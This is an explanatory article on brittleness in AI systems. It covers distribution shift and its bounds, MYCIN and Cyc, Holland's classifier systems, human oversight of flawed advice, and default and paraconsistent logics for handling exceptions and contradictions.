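# Brittleness in AI systems: why small unanticipated changes break competent behaviour, and what has been tried against it

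## What brittleness means and how it is measured

Brittleness in artificial intelligence (AI) is a sharp loss of performance after a change that people would call minor and that a system's makers had not prepared it for. A program may sort mail or steer a vehicle well for months, then fail at most of what it tries because a phrase, a sensor or a road surface differs slightly from what its rules or training data covered. People usually adjust to the same change without much thought. As *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) recounts, brittleness was a main criticism of classical AI's expert systems, which reasoned from hand-written rules, and the criticism has returned with large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots.

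Much of the vocabulary comes from Anderson and Perlis, whose *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005) called brittleness "arguably the single most important problem in AI". They define a *perturbation* as any change, in the world or in the system itself, that affects performance. *Performance* includes task success, average reward over time, speed of reasoning, and any other measurable aspect of the system's operation. *Perturbation tolerance* is the ability to return quickly to the expected level of performance after a perturbation.

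Under that last definition, a change counts as a perturbation only if it affects performance, so a system that carries on exactly as before has not tolerated anything. Tolerance in this sense means recovering after performance drops, whereas the engineering term *robustness* usually means keeping performance steady in the first place. In *Lost in Vagueness*, a paper on the robustness rules in the European Union's AI Act, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) describe a robust system as one whose performance under small perturbations stays similar to its unperturbed performance. They add that this description is of little practical use until someone specifies which performance has to stay similar, under which changes, and how much variation is acceptable.

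An *anomaly* is a mismatch between an expectation and an observation, where an *expectation* is a stored prediction about the system's own performance or the result of an action. Anderson and Perlis give the example of a driverless vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge race that kept trying to drive through a fence it could not detect. If the vehicle had stored an expectation of forward progress, it could have registered an anomaly without detecting the fence. Anderson and Perlis write as if every perturbation produced an anomaly, because performance departs from its expected level, but this holds only if the system can observe the measure that fell. A spam filter, for example, does not receive correct labels for incoming mail, so its accuracy can collapse without producing an anomaly.

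Telling brittleness from incompetence takes two measurements. A translation program is brittle only if it does well under some stated conditions and much worse after a small change to them, whereas one that garbles half its sentences every day is bad at translation. One safeguard is to count only the cases that a system got right before the change. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) compared twelve language models on safety decisions and recomputed their brittleness scores on the 238 scenarios that all twelve answered correctly. The ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.993), so the differences in brittleness were not just differences in skill. High ordinary accuracy did not guarantee low brittleness. *Brittlebench* (2026) instead separates the difficulty of a task from sensitivity to its wording, and reports that changes that preserve the meaning can cut scores on widely used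 tests by up to about 21%. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* tests whether models can tell if an item belongs to a short, explicitly listed set, a task so easy that a perfect score is a fair expectation.

### Four kinds of system

A rule-based system reasons from a knowledge base of facts and if-then rules that people wrote. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on bacterial infections, is a well-known example. Separate software, the inference engine, applies the rules to the facts of a case and adds the resulting conclusions to those facts. Such a system goes wrong when no rule covers the case, or when a rule applies in a situation its author did not anticipate.

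A trained classifier assigns inputs to categories without written rules. A learning procedure sets its internal numbers, called weights, using many examples labelled with the right answers. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a spam filter that is trained on existing users' mail and then used for a new user. People largely agree on what spam is, but each user receives a different mix of mail.

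A reinforcement learner gradually forms a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, by trying actions and receiving rewards. If someone moves the reward after training, the policy still leads to the old spot until enough unrewarded trips have changed it.

A language model becomes an agent when the software around it turns some of its text into actions, such as searching the web, running code or editing files. The software adds the results to the model's input, and the model produces the next step. Its competence comes from training on huge quantities of text, so nobody has a list of the situations it can handle. A reworded instruction or an error message in an unfamiliar format may cause it to fail.

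### Kinds of change

In machine learning, a change of circumstances is usually called distribution shift, meaning that the cases a system handles in use differ statistically from those it was trained or tested on. In this section, *x* stands for an input and *y* for its correct answer.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, p(x), changes, while the right answer to any given input, p(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. In label shift, the mix of answers, p(y), changes, while the inputs that go with each answer, p(x|y), stay the same. Medical diagnosis fits this pattern because diseases cause symptoms, as the chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* points out. During an epidemic, more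 patients have flu, but their symptoms are much like those of last year's flu patients. In concept shift, the right answer to a given input, p(y|x), changes. For example, a newsletter that a user once welcomed becomes spam when she loses interest in it, even though its text is the same. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts the shifts that affect today's large general-purpose models in the same way.

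A monitor can look for a change in the mix of inputs without knowing any right answers. It cannot find pure concept shift this way, because the right answers change while the mix of inputs stays the same. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that concept shift also has no definite value for inputs that could not occur before, which is where the distinction would be most useful. Measuring it requires comparing the old and new right answers for the same input, and the old data don't determine an old answer for these inputs. Chen and Xia instead compare new inputs mainly with nearby old ones.

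The changes described so far can all happen by accident. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) lists adversarial shift separately, as the case where someone chooses inputs to make the system err. A system that fails on 2% of ordinary cases may fail on nearly all of an attacker's, because the attacker searches for cases like the 2% and sends only those. A test for one kind of change can therefore miss weaknesses to the other. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of medical image classifiers. In one, researchers ran six kinds of attack against a kidney cancer detector. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis detector on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones as well. Both studies tested robustness, but a hospital could infer little about how a system would do on one test from a good result on the other.

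### How small is a small change?

In one precise sense, a change that makes a fixed system collapse cannot be small. Call the old mix of cases P and the new mix Q, where a case is an input together with its right answer. The total-variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of cases:

TV(P, Q) = the maximum, over all sets A, of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

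It runs from 0, when the mixes are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. Now let F be the set of cases that the system gets wrong. Its old failure rate is P(F) and its new one is Q(F). Since F is one of the sets that the maximum ranges over,

Q(F) − P(F) ≤ TV(P, Q).

The failure rate can rise by no more than the distance between the two mixes. If the system behaves partly at random, each case counts towards F in proportion to its chance of failure, and the same limit holds. Mohri's lecture slides, *Adaptation Theory and Algorithms*, contain the core of the argument, which is that with right-or-wrong scoring, the change in error equals the change in the probability of the cases the system gets wrong. Ben-David and colleagues prove a version that keeps any change in the right answers as a separate term and uses a distance twice as large. If the right answer is treated as part of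 the case, a single distance covers changes in both.

If a system fails on 2% of cases and the new mix lies within 0.01 of the old one, its failure rate can rise to at most 3%. If its success rate falls from 98% to 40%, its failure rate rises from 2% to 60%, so the distance must be at least 0.58 and the two mixes share at most 42% of their probability.

Yet the change behind such a fall may be easy to describe. If a mail provider starts adding a line to the foot of every message, and no earlier message contained that line, each message looks almost the same as before, but the old mix gave all the altered messages a probability of zero. The distance is therefore 1, its maximum, and the bound sets no limit on the damage. Similarly, if a hospital switches its records from Fahrenheit to Celsius, this one change of convention means that every rule about fever receives numbers it was not written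 for. A brittle failure follows a change that is small in description, in appearance or in the number of rules altered, but large in its effect on the probabilities that the system depends on.

A large distance makes a collapse possible but does not guarantee one. A person, for example, reads the mail with the extra line as easily as the mail without it. Whether performance collapses depends on how much of the shifted probability falls on cases the system gets wrong.

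For an agent, the relevant case is a whole task, so small differences at each step accumulate. If every step of a 100-step task stays within 0.01 of the old mix, the distance between the old and new tasks can reach 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63, which is enough to allow the 58-point fall from 98% to 40%.

The theorem in *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) is compatible with the bound, although the paper argues that arbitrarily small shifts in the mix of tasks can make a system cease to qualify as an artificial general intelligence. The proof takes one task that the system fails and mixes it into the old distribution with weight η. The distance between the old and new distributions is then at most η, and failures make up at least a share η of the new mix. But the proof works only if η is larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. If the pass mark is 95%, the added task must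 make up more than 5% of the new mix. The theorem shows that a system can slip below the mark after only a small drop in performance, which is a much weaker result than a collapse.

A change can also be measured by how far the inputs move. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the old inputs must be shifted to turn them into the new ones, so a set of slightly darker photographs is close to the original set. This is nearer to the everyday meaning of "small", but a guarantee based on it needs an extra assumption. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the loss of accuracy in these terms for a smoothed model, whose result is an average over randomly altered copies of each input. Chen and Xia's bound requires the system's output to change gradually as the input changes. In a brittle system, two nearly identical inputs can produce quite different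 outputs, so a small Wasserstein distance guarantees very little.

The total-variation distance also has practical weaknesses that make it more useful for reasoning about a failure than for predicting one. Ben-David and colleagues point out that finite samples do not give accurate estimates of it for arbitrary distributions, and that it includes differences that don't affect the mistakes a given type of classifier can make.

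### Measures and remedies

The most common measure of brittleness is the drop in performance, the score before a change minus the score after it. Whether a system counts as brittle can depend on which score is used. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a video filter for children, which should block some harmless clips rather than let a harmful one through, with a shoplifting detector, whose operators may tolerate false alerts if it catches most thieves. A change that made the filter flag more clips would harm its main purpose far less than a change that made it flag fewer.

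Time to recover is the number of steps, trials or hours until performance returns to its expected level. Anderson and Perlis include speed in their definition of perturbation tolerance, but when they report their experiment they equate tolerance with performance after the perturbation. This single score may not distinguish a deep, short dip from a shallow, permanent one. A learner that earns nothing for a tenth of the test and then recovers fully has the same average as one that earns a tenth less throughout the test.

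Two more numbers are used to evaluate monitors, the systems that watch for failures. The detection rate is the share of failures that a monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successes that it flags by mistake. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successes. At a 2% failure rate, a thousand cases contain 20 failures, of which it flags 18, and 980 successes, of which it flags 49. Nearly three in four alarms are false. If the failure rate jumps to 60% and the monitor's two rates stay the same, 540 of its 560 alarms are real. The many false alarms when failures are rare make it tempting to turn the monitor down, which would leave it less sensitive if failures became common.

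A remedy can prevent a failure, detect it or recover from it. Prevention, through wider rules or more varied training data, should make the measured drop in performance smaller. Detection lets a system or its operators stop before more harm follows, and recovery restores performance. Anderson and Perlis accepted that designers can often foresee problems and build in specific mechanisms for them, but doubted that this was the best long-term strategy. They focused on detection and recovery. In their design, the metacognitive loop, a system notes an anomaly, assesses it and guides a response into place. They considered detection useful even without repair, since a system that cannot work out what is wrong can still ask for help, try something else or give up and move to another task.

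## Expert systems and the diagnosis of missing common sense, 1970s to 2000s

MYCIN was an expert system for bacterial infections. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, reported that when people used MYCIN as intended, it outscored medical students, interns and practising physicians, and matched specialists in bacterial disease who worked in the same way. He nevertheless chose it to explain why such programs were brittle.

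In a consultation, MYCIN prompted the doctor for the patient's name, sex and age, then for suspected organisms, sites of infection, symptoms and laboratory results, and finally recommended a course of antibiotics. The doctor answered in single words or stock phrases, so the program never had to interpret ordinary English.

MYCIN's if-then rules were *production rules*, each with a pattern and an action. If the pattern matches the facts of the case, the program fills in the rule's variables with the matching values and carries out the action. Otherwise it tries another rule. A simplified rule might read, "If organism O came from the blood, stains gram-negative and is rod-shaped, then record some evidence that O belongs to family F." When the laboratory reports such an organism, the program substitutes it for O and records this evidence, which other rules can then use.

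A program's *ontology* is the set of things its variables can stand for, and it limits what the program can have information about. MYCIN's ontology contained bacteria, symptoms, tests, possible sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Strictly speaking, it did not contain patients either. The program collected many facts about the patient at hand, but no variable ranged over patients, and it never compared one patient's infection with another's. McCarthy pointed out that this would make it hard to modify MYCIN to learn from experience.

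### The cholera case

If a doctor tells MYCIN that a patient has the cholera bacterium in his intestines, the program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss from his damaged intestines long before that.

MYCIN's rules lead from findings to a treatment without predicting its effects. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about those effects, but only their conclusions went into the program. Adding predictions would not have been simple. In the lecture, McCarthy said that every system he knew of described an event by the new situation it produced. This kind of description doesn't cover two processes running at once, such as a drug killing bacteria while the patient dehydrates. He called finding a convenient formalism for concurrent events a major unsolved problem of AI.

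Researchers came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, so a doctor who entered the bacterium that causes it got the reply "unrecognized response". This was unhelpful, but it showed the doctor the need to look elsewhere. The cholera advice gave no such warning because it looked like any other advice. MYCIN made no prediction about whether the patient would survive, so it could not detect an anomaly in the case.

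McCarthy argued that expert systems are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually don't recognise their own limitations. He doubted that adding more production rules would make them easier to extend. People know that colliding objects often make a noise, and they can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain one they heard, or work out that the dog will bark if an intruder steps on the gravel. A production rule contains such a fact only as part of one procedure. In 1987 McCarthy guessed that MYCIN would need a new foundation to deal with events that occur over time, though its existing rules might carry over more or less intact.

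He was more cautious about whether MYCIN itself needed common sense. In the discussion after the lecture, he said the answer was unclear because the physician was there to supply common sense, and that chess programs did without it. The specialists he consulted also disagreed. Some thought doctors could safely use MYCIN if someone kept its database up to date, while others thought it was nowhere near usable outside experiments because it couldn't detect when a case was beyond its limits.

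### Cyc and the million facts

Douglas Lenat accepted the diagnosis and set out to supply the missing common sense. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, described a project to write down, over about ten years, the general knowledge that people fall back on when their expertise fails. That knowledge included the contents of an encyclopedia and, more importantly, what its writers assume readers already know, such as that nobody can be in two places at once. Cyc would store this knowledge in *frames*, named records with labelled slots that point to other frames.

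They explained the benefit with a seemingly harmless rule. If a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the patient says yes, the program concludes that the patient has x. An expert system can use this rule for a long time before somebody traces a wrong diagnosis to it, perhaps because a patient lied about drug use. The builders then add an exception, and later another. People see the exceptions easily because they know what an interview is. The program lacks that knowledge, and would apply the rule in the same way if it were written as "if F083(A, B, C) returns D, then F002(B, C) holds."

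Cyc would make the person who enters the rule connect its terms to frames it already has. Being asked something in an interview is a kind of querying, querying is a kind of communicating, and it also involves remembering. Those general frames list constraints: the listener must understand the message, the speaker must want to convey it, and the memory must be accurate. Cyc collects the constraints on every step of the action and negates each one. In symbols, the exceptions to a rule r are

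U(r) = { not c : c is a constraint on some step of the action in r }.

This gives six exceptions to the interview rule that no one had to foresee when writing it. The patient may have misunderstood the question, misremembered the answer or preferred not to tell the truth. The doctor may have misunderstood the reply, misremembered what it meant or not really wanted to ask the question. Cyc could then mark the last as unlikely, using its knowledge that doctors are there to serve their patients.

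The same method could in principle catch the cholera error if the general frame for treatment contained the constraint that the patient stays alive until the treatment works. Negating that constraint gives the exception "unless the patient dies first". But someone would have to enter the constraint, and the system would have to work out that a cholera patient loses fluid faster than tetracycline takes effect, which requires reasoning about concurrent events, the problem McCarthy raised. Lenat and colleagues proposed generating exceptions either when someone enters a rule or later, when the expert system gets stuck. The later option would not have helped the cholera patient, because MYCIN didn't get stuck.

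In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) turned the plan into a general claim about intelligence. Expert systems, they wrote, operate on a high plateau of competence and fall off sharply at its edge. A program for diagnosing skin disease might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. People also reach the limits of their knowledge, but their competence declines more gradually because they can use more general knowledge. An engineer facing an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general electronics, then what she knows about electrical devices (turn it off and on), then about machines (shake it). Lenat and Feigenbaum's *Breadth Hypothesis* is that intelligent behaviour in unexpected situations often requires falling back on more general knowledge or drawing an analogy with specific knowledge from a distant field.

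Analogy would work by matching slots between frames. For example, irrigation moves water to plants and helps them grow, much as teaching moves knowledge to students and helps them learn. A system that has both frames can line up the corresponding slots and then check whether a fact about one also holds for the other. Lenat and colleagues hoped that a medical program with no applicable rule might borrow one from warfare, where containing an invasion resembles containing an infection.

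Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that a knowledge base of fewer than a million frames would bring a significant gain. Building it would take a decade and about two centuries of one person's work, and would cost about $50 million. One of their estimates of its size multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each. Another assumed that people add four entries an hour to long-term memory from birth to age 21, which they counted as 200,000 hours, giving about 800,000 entries. They expected that once the knowledge base was large enough, the system would learn faster by reading, and eventually by doing research.

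They admitted that the evidence that systems need broad knowledge was weaker than the evidence that expertise needs specialised knowledge. Most of it consisted of failures, such as language programs that could not tell who was flying in "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York" without knowing about statues and air travel. Such cases show that missing knowledge can cause an error, but not whether a system that has the knowledge will find the right piece when it is needed.

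Cyc's builders expected everyday knowledge to emerge as they encoded encyclopedia articles. In a 1985 note, *Encyclopedia of common sense knowledge*, McCarthy argued that capturing this knowledge would take a special, concerted effort. Two years later he gave Lenat and Feigenbaum the example of a system that has facts about horses and about children's birthday parties, but nothing that connects them. If someone proposes bringing a horse to the party, the system must work out whether the horse suits the children's ages, what to do with frightened children, and whether the others should watch while each takes a turn. No single frame contains the answers, so the system has to combine facts from several.

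### What Cyc became and how it was tested

Cyc was scheduled to take ten years, but Lenat continued it for decades longer through his company, Cycorp. It grew to millions of pieces of knowledge, and by 2019 it also had more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules, programs that draw particular kinds of conclusion from that knowledge. Lenat (1995) wrote that he and Mary Shepherd had begun in 1984 "knowing we had little chance of success", but had seen no alternative.

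The 1985 plan had included good tests. Lenat and colleagues proposed to connect Cyc to existing expert systems and measure how much they improved, and to count how often an analogy kept a program working in a situation that would otherwise have broken it. They also proposed to track how many new everyday concepts each encyclopedia article required. In the autumn of 1985 each article required dozens, and they guessed that the number would settle at about one for every ten articles after the first few thousand. Failure to fall would suggest that the body of common-sense knowledge was much larger than they had assumed.

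Project Halo, an outside evaluation that began in 2002, tested whether knowledge bases could answer unseen questions from an Advanced Placement chemistry exam, a first-year college-level test taken by American school pupils. The company Vulcan hired three teams to build the knowledge bases, one from Cycorp, one from the German company Ontoprise, and one from the research institute SRI International, which had help from Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin. The six-month pilot covered a limited part of the syllabus, and the systems answered between 30% and 50% of the relevant questions correctly.

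The questions were new to the systems, which made the exam a better test than a demonstration with examples chosen by the builders. But all the teams knew the subject in advance and wrote knowledge for it, so a score of 40% measures competence in chemistry they had prepared for. To measure brittleness as well, the organisers would have needed to change the task after the teams had finished, for example by describing a familiar reaction in an unfamiliar setting such as a kitchen, and compare the scores.

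The exam could not isolate the value of everyday knowledge either. That would require running the same chemistry rules with and without Cyc's general knowledge and comparing the results. Lenat and colleagues had proposed measuring this gain in 1985. A textbook exam is also unlikely to show much of it, because the textbook states most of what a student needs.

### Holland's alternative: systems that learn their rules

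John Holland, a computer scientist known for his work on genetic algorithms, saw a different cause. If people write all the rules, the system has none for situations they didn't foresee. His 1986 chapter "Escaping Brittleness" proposed general-purpose learning algorithms for rule-based systems, so that a system could make new rules and discard bad ones as it went along. In *Induction*, a book written the same year, he and his colleagues promised learning "without the 'brittleness' characteristic of most expert systems" (quoted in Bull and Kovacs, *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*).

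Holland's design, the *classifier system*, represents each situation as a string of ones and zeros called a message. One digit might record whether an obstacle is ahead, another whether it is moving. Each rule, or classifier, has a condition of the same length, written with 1, 0 and #, where # matches either digit. The condition 1##0 matches any four-digit message that starts with 1 and ends with 0. The system compares all its rules with the message at once, so several may match.

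Matching rules compete in an auction. Each rule has a strength and bids a fraction of it to act. More specific rules usually bid more, so a narrow exception can override a broad default. The winner transfers its bid to the rules that acted just before it and enabled it to bid, and it receives any reward its own action brings. Holland called this scheme the *bucket brigade*. Over many rounds, it passes credit for a success back to the early steps that made it possible.

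This arithmetic also determines how quickly the system recovers from a change. Suppose a rule bids 10% of its strength and earns 30 units each time it acts. Its strength settles at 300, where its bid equals its earnings. If the world changes and the rule now earns nothing, it loses a tenth of its strength with every use. After seven uses its strength has fallen to about 143, and a rival of equal specificity and strength 150 overtakes it. The system tolerates the perturbation, in Anderson and Perlis's sense, but only after seven mistakes.

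A genetic algorithm supplies new rules. It copies strong rules, swaps parts between the copies, occasionally changes a symbol, and replaces weak rules with the results. If 1##0 and #10# swap their second halves, the offspring are 1#0# and #1#0. Most offspring may be useless, but those soon lose strength in the auction. Later versions of the method have done well on practical problems, especially in data mining.

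Lenat and Feigenbaum objected to learning as a starting point. Lenat's program AM had applied a few hundred rules of thumb to about 100 simple mathematical concepts, and its successor Eurisko had run for several thousand hours of computer time in half a dozen fields. Both produced surprising results, then stopped producing new ideas. Lenat and Feigenbaum blamed the small amount of knowledge the programs began with, and concluded that a system that has little knowledge will also learn slowly.

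McCarthy's discussion of learning suggests that a program can't learn a change in behaviour it has no way to represent, however much time it has. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could find the best values for its numerical settings, but some kinds of good play didn't correspond to any setting. The same limit applies to a classifier system, in which people decide what each digit of the message means. If no digit or combination of digits reflects the patient's fluid loss, no amount of breeding will produce a rule that responds to it.

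Learning from reward also requires failures that are tolerable and reported to the system. A game-playing program can lose a thousand games as it learns, but a medical program could correct its cholera rule this way only after several patients had died and someone had recorded the deaths in the system. Holland's approach therefore suits repeated tasks with quick feedback much better than the rare, dangerous cases that worried McCarthy.

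### When the user supplies the common sense

Many designers of expert systems relied on a simpler protection, leaving the final decision to a person. A doctor who gets the tetracycline advice presumably knows that the diarrhoea needs treatment as well. In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) call this the typical "safety valve" for situations that designers failed to anticipate.

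They tested it with the Flight Planning Testbed, a program that helped users find fuel-efficient routes for commercial jets. On average, users planned better with the program, but in some cases its brittle advice led some of them to do worse. The same group evaluated three versions of flight-planning software with thirty pilots in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*. They assumed that the model or knowledge base behind such a tool is likely to be incomplete for any complex real-world task. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, likewise trace brittleness to incomplete models and fallible methods.

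An average improvement is limited reassurance, because the person is there mainly for the cases in which the program fails. Suppose a program gives bad advice in 2% of cases and an expert working alone would avoid 90% of those errors. Together they should fail in 0.2% of cases. If seeing the bad advice lowers the expert's rate to 60%, they fail in 0.8%, four times as often. The flight-planning result suggests that such influence is real, so a designer cannot estimate the joint failure rate by multiplying the program's error rate by that of an unaided expert.

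### Whether facts are enough

In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) agree that expert systems failed partly because they lacked everyday facts, and that Lenat was justified in pursuing such facts. They object that the field then treated common sense as mostly a matter of facts. They define it as the ability to use ordinary, experiential knowledge effectively to achieve practical goals. A person can know facts, such as that a grizzly bear weighs more than a wheelbarrow, and still act foolishly.

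Brachman and Levesque compare systems like Cyc to calculators. A person chooses the question, supplies the relevant facts and presses a button, and the system returns a conclusion. In 2019 Lenat described the complex inferences Cyc could make about *Romeo and Juliet*, but Cyc did not use those conclusions to decide what to do next. The user still had to supply much of what Brachman and Levesque consider common sense, such as choosing what to think about, when to try again and when to give up.

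Brachman and Levesque's strongest evidence is that, after decades of work, this line of research had produced no system with broad and reliable common sense. That is a serious failure for a project meant to produce results in ten years, but it doesn't identify the cause. Cyc may have lacked the right facts, stored them in a poor form or taken too long to find them. Brachman and Levesque offer no experiment that separates these explanations from their own.

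Cyc's builders had also thought about control. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued in 1987 that strategies for reasoning are themselves knowledge, and that a system could choose a strategy, monitor its progress for a while and switch if other knowledge favoured a different one. Brachman and Levesque acknowledge that Cyc's reasoning modules put part of this into practice, though they still found the larger organisation missing. In *The Promise and Limitations of AI*, a talk given two years before Brachman and Levesque's paper, Lenat (2019) described both logical and statistical systems as brittle, again using the example of a program that diagnoses measles, and proposed making the two kinds work together.

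The disagreement is partly about what should trigger common sense. Brachman and Levesque think that people follow routines for most of the day and turn to common sense when something unusual interrupts the routine. A program built on that model needs a way to detect when its routine no longer fits. MYCIN's cholera consultation gave no such signal, because the bacterium the doctor named matched a rule and the program printed a prescription.

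## Exceptions and contradictions in logic-based systems, 1980 to 2005

Repairing MYCIN by adding facts and rules about dehydration could have caused new problems if the program had reasoned in classical logic, the standard system of deduction in mathematics. Classical logic is poorly suited to handling exceptions and contradictions. Rules about the everyday world have more exceptions than anyone can list, and a large collection of facts and rules is likely to contain contradictions.

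### Rules that nobody can finish

McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) considers the rule that a person with a rowboat can cross a river. The rule holds only if the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and fit each other, the boat does not leak, and no sea monster swallows it. Each added condition makes the rule harder to apply, because a program has to establish all of them before it can conclude that the person can cross, and somebody can always think of another. McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*.

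Leaving the conditions out doesn't help, because classical logic is *monotonic*, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. A proof remains valid when premises are added, because each line is still a premise or follows from earlier lines. A program with the rule "all birds fly" concludes that Tweety the bird flies. If it is then given the facts that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly, it concludes that Tweety doesn't fly, but it also still concludes that Tweety flies.

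*Default reasoning* allows a program to draw a conclusion when it has no information to the contrary, and to withdraw it later. Raymond Reiter's default logic, also from 1980, does this with a special kind of rule. TU Dresden's *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) gives the standard example:

bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)

If x is a bird and nothing in the knowledge base contradicts the claim that x flies, the program may conclude that x flies. Once the knowledge base contains the facts that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins do not fly, the rule no longer applies to Tweety.

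McCarthy's *circumscription* instead adds the assumption that as few things as possible have some chosen property. Let A(P) stand for the known facts, which mention a property P. Circumscribing P adds the following sentence for any property Φ that someone cares to substitute:

[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))

If the facts about a property P would still hold with another property Φ in its place, and everything with Φ also has P, then only things with Φ have P. For example, if the only facts are that three named objects are blocks, taking Φ to be "is one of those three" yields the conclusion that there are no other blocks. If someone adds a fourth block to the facts, that conclusion no longer follows.

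For rules with exceptions, the property to minimise is abnormality. McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, wrote out axioms about birds in which a thing can be abnormal in one aspect and normal in others. A shortened version has three rules:

1. If x is a bird and is not abnormal in aspect 1, x flies.
2. If x is a penguin, x is a bird and is abnormal in aspect 1.
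3. If x is a penguin and is not abnormal in aspect 2, x does not fly.

If the program has only the fact that Tweety is a bird, nothing forces Tweety to be abnormal, so under circumscription Tweety is normal and, by rule 1, flies. If we add the fact that Tweety is a penguin, rule 2 makes Tweety abnormal in aspect 1, which blocks rule 1. Nothing makes Tweety abnormal in aspect 2, so by rule 3 Tweety does not fly. The program never draws both conclusions at once. Because the aspects are separate, it can still infer by default that Tweety has feathers, and rule 3 allows for an exceptional penguin that flies.

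### What defaults cost

When defaults conflict, someone has to decide which takes precedence. In one of McCarthy's examples, things in general don't fly, canaries do, and Tweety is a canary. Tweety is either an abnormal thing that flies or an abnormal canary that doesn't. Each option needs one abnormality, so circumscription can't choose between them, although people would normally conclude that Tweety flies. McCarthy's remedy, *prioritized circumscription*, ranks the kinds of abnormality and minimises the most important first. But a new layer of exceptions may require a new ranking, and he had no general method for stating priorities. In a knowledge base as large as Cyc's, someone adding a default might have to rank it against defaults that other people wrote years earlier.

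Someone also has to choose which properties the program may adjust while it minimises abnormality. In the bird example, McCarthy let it adjust which things are abnormal and which fly. If it may also adjust which things are birds, penguins, ostriches and canaries, it can get rid of all abnormality by concluding that there are no birds.

Circumscription was also difficult to compute. Its formula is a statement about all properties Φ, so it belongs to second-order logic, where no proof procedure finds every valid conclusion. In some restricted cases the formula reduces to ordinary first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some" applied to objects. Still, McCarthy reported that no reasoning or problem-solving program yet used circumscription. He checked a bird example with an interactive theorem prover called EKL. The proof took 21 steps, and he had to supply the crucial substitution himself.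 It stated that the things that fly are the birds that aren't ostriches, which was also the conclusion of the proof.

Default logic avoids second-order formulas, but a program has to check consistency each time it applies a default. McCarthy knew of no program that checked consistency by finding a model, a situation in which all the sentences are true.

Neither method helps when nothing in the knowledge base indicates an exception. If no fact there implies that the oars are missing, a robot using circumscription concludes that the boat is usable and sets off for it. McCarthy called circumscription a "rule of conjecture" because its conclusions are correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. When the robot reaches the boat and sees that it has no oars, this observation contradicts its earlier conclusion.

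### Why one contradiction is enough

Suppose one clinic's records say that a patient is allergic to penicillin and another's say that she isn't. Let P be the sentence that she is allergic, and let Q be any sentence at all, such as "the patient in the next bed needs brain surgery". A program that accepts "P and not-P" can prove Q in three steps:

1. From "P and not-P", infer P.
2. From P, infer "P or Q", since an "or" sentence is true if either half is.
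3. "P and not-P" also yields not-P, which rules out the first half of "P or Q", so infer Q.

The same steps prove not-Q. The philosopher Graham Priest calls a logic with this feature *explosive*. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis call the result the "swamping problem" in *Reasoning Situated in Time I* (1990). A program might never search for such a proof, but the logic permits it, so one wrong entry about one patient can undermine the answers about all the others.

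A system that uses first-order logic can't always guard against contradictions by checking that its knowledge base is consistent before accepting each new sentence. A sentence q follows from a set A exactly when A together with not-q is inconsistent, so a program that could always decide consistency could also always decide what follows from what. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. A systematic search will eventually find a contradiction if there is one. If there isn't, the search may run forever, and no general method can determine whether a search that is still running will ever finish.

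The problem is solvable for plain yes-or-no sentences without "all" or "some", because a program can try every combination of true and false. But 100 independent sentences have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. More efficient methods often skip most of them, but not reliably enough for a program that has to act within seconds.

### Living with contradictions

Jon Doyle's *truth maintenance system*, from 1979, records the reasons for each belief. When a contradiction arises, a separate process traces those reasons back to their underlying assumptions and withdraws one, together with the conclusions that depended on it. In the penicillin case, it would trace the conflict to the two clinics' records. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis objected to this separation because the main reasoner is idle while the special process revises beliefs, even though resolving a conflict about birds takes the same knowledge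 of birds as any other reasoning about them. Likewise, choosing between the clinics' records requires medical knowledge, such as which clinic gave the patient an allergy test.

*Paraconsistent logics* are logics that are not explosive. *Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world* (Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues, 2008) describes four ways to build one. The first is to change the axioms or rules, for instance by giving up step 3 of the proof above. The second is to accept only what follows from every consistent part of the knowledge base that cannot be enlarged without creating a contradiction. If the knowledge base also contains the patient's blood group, there are two such parts, one with the allergy and one with its absence, and both include the blood group. The program therefore keeps the blood group and draws no conclusion about the allergy.

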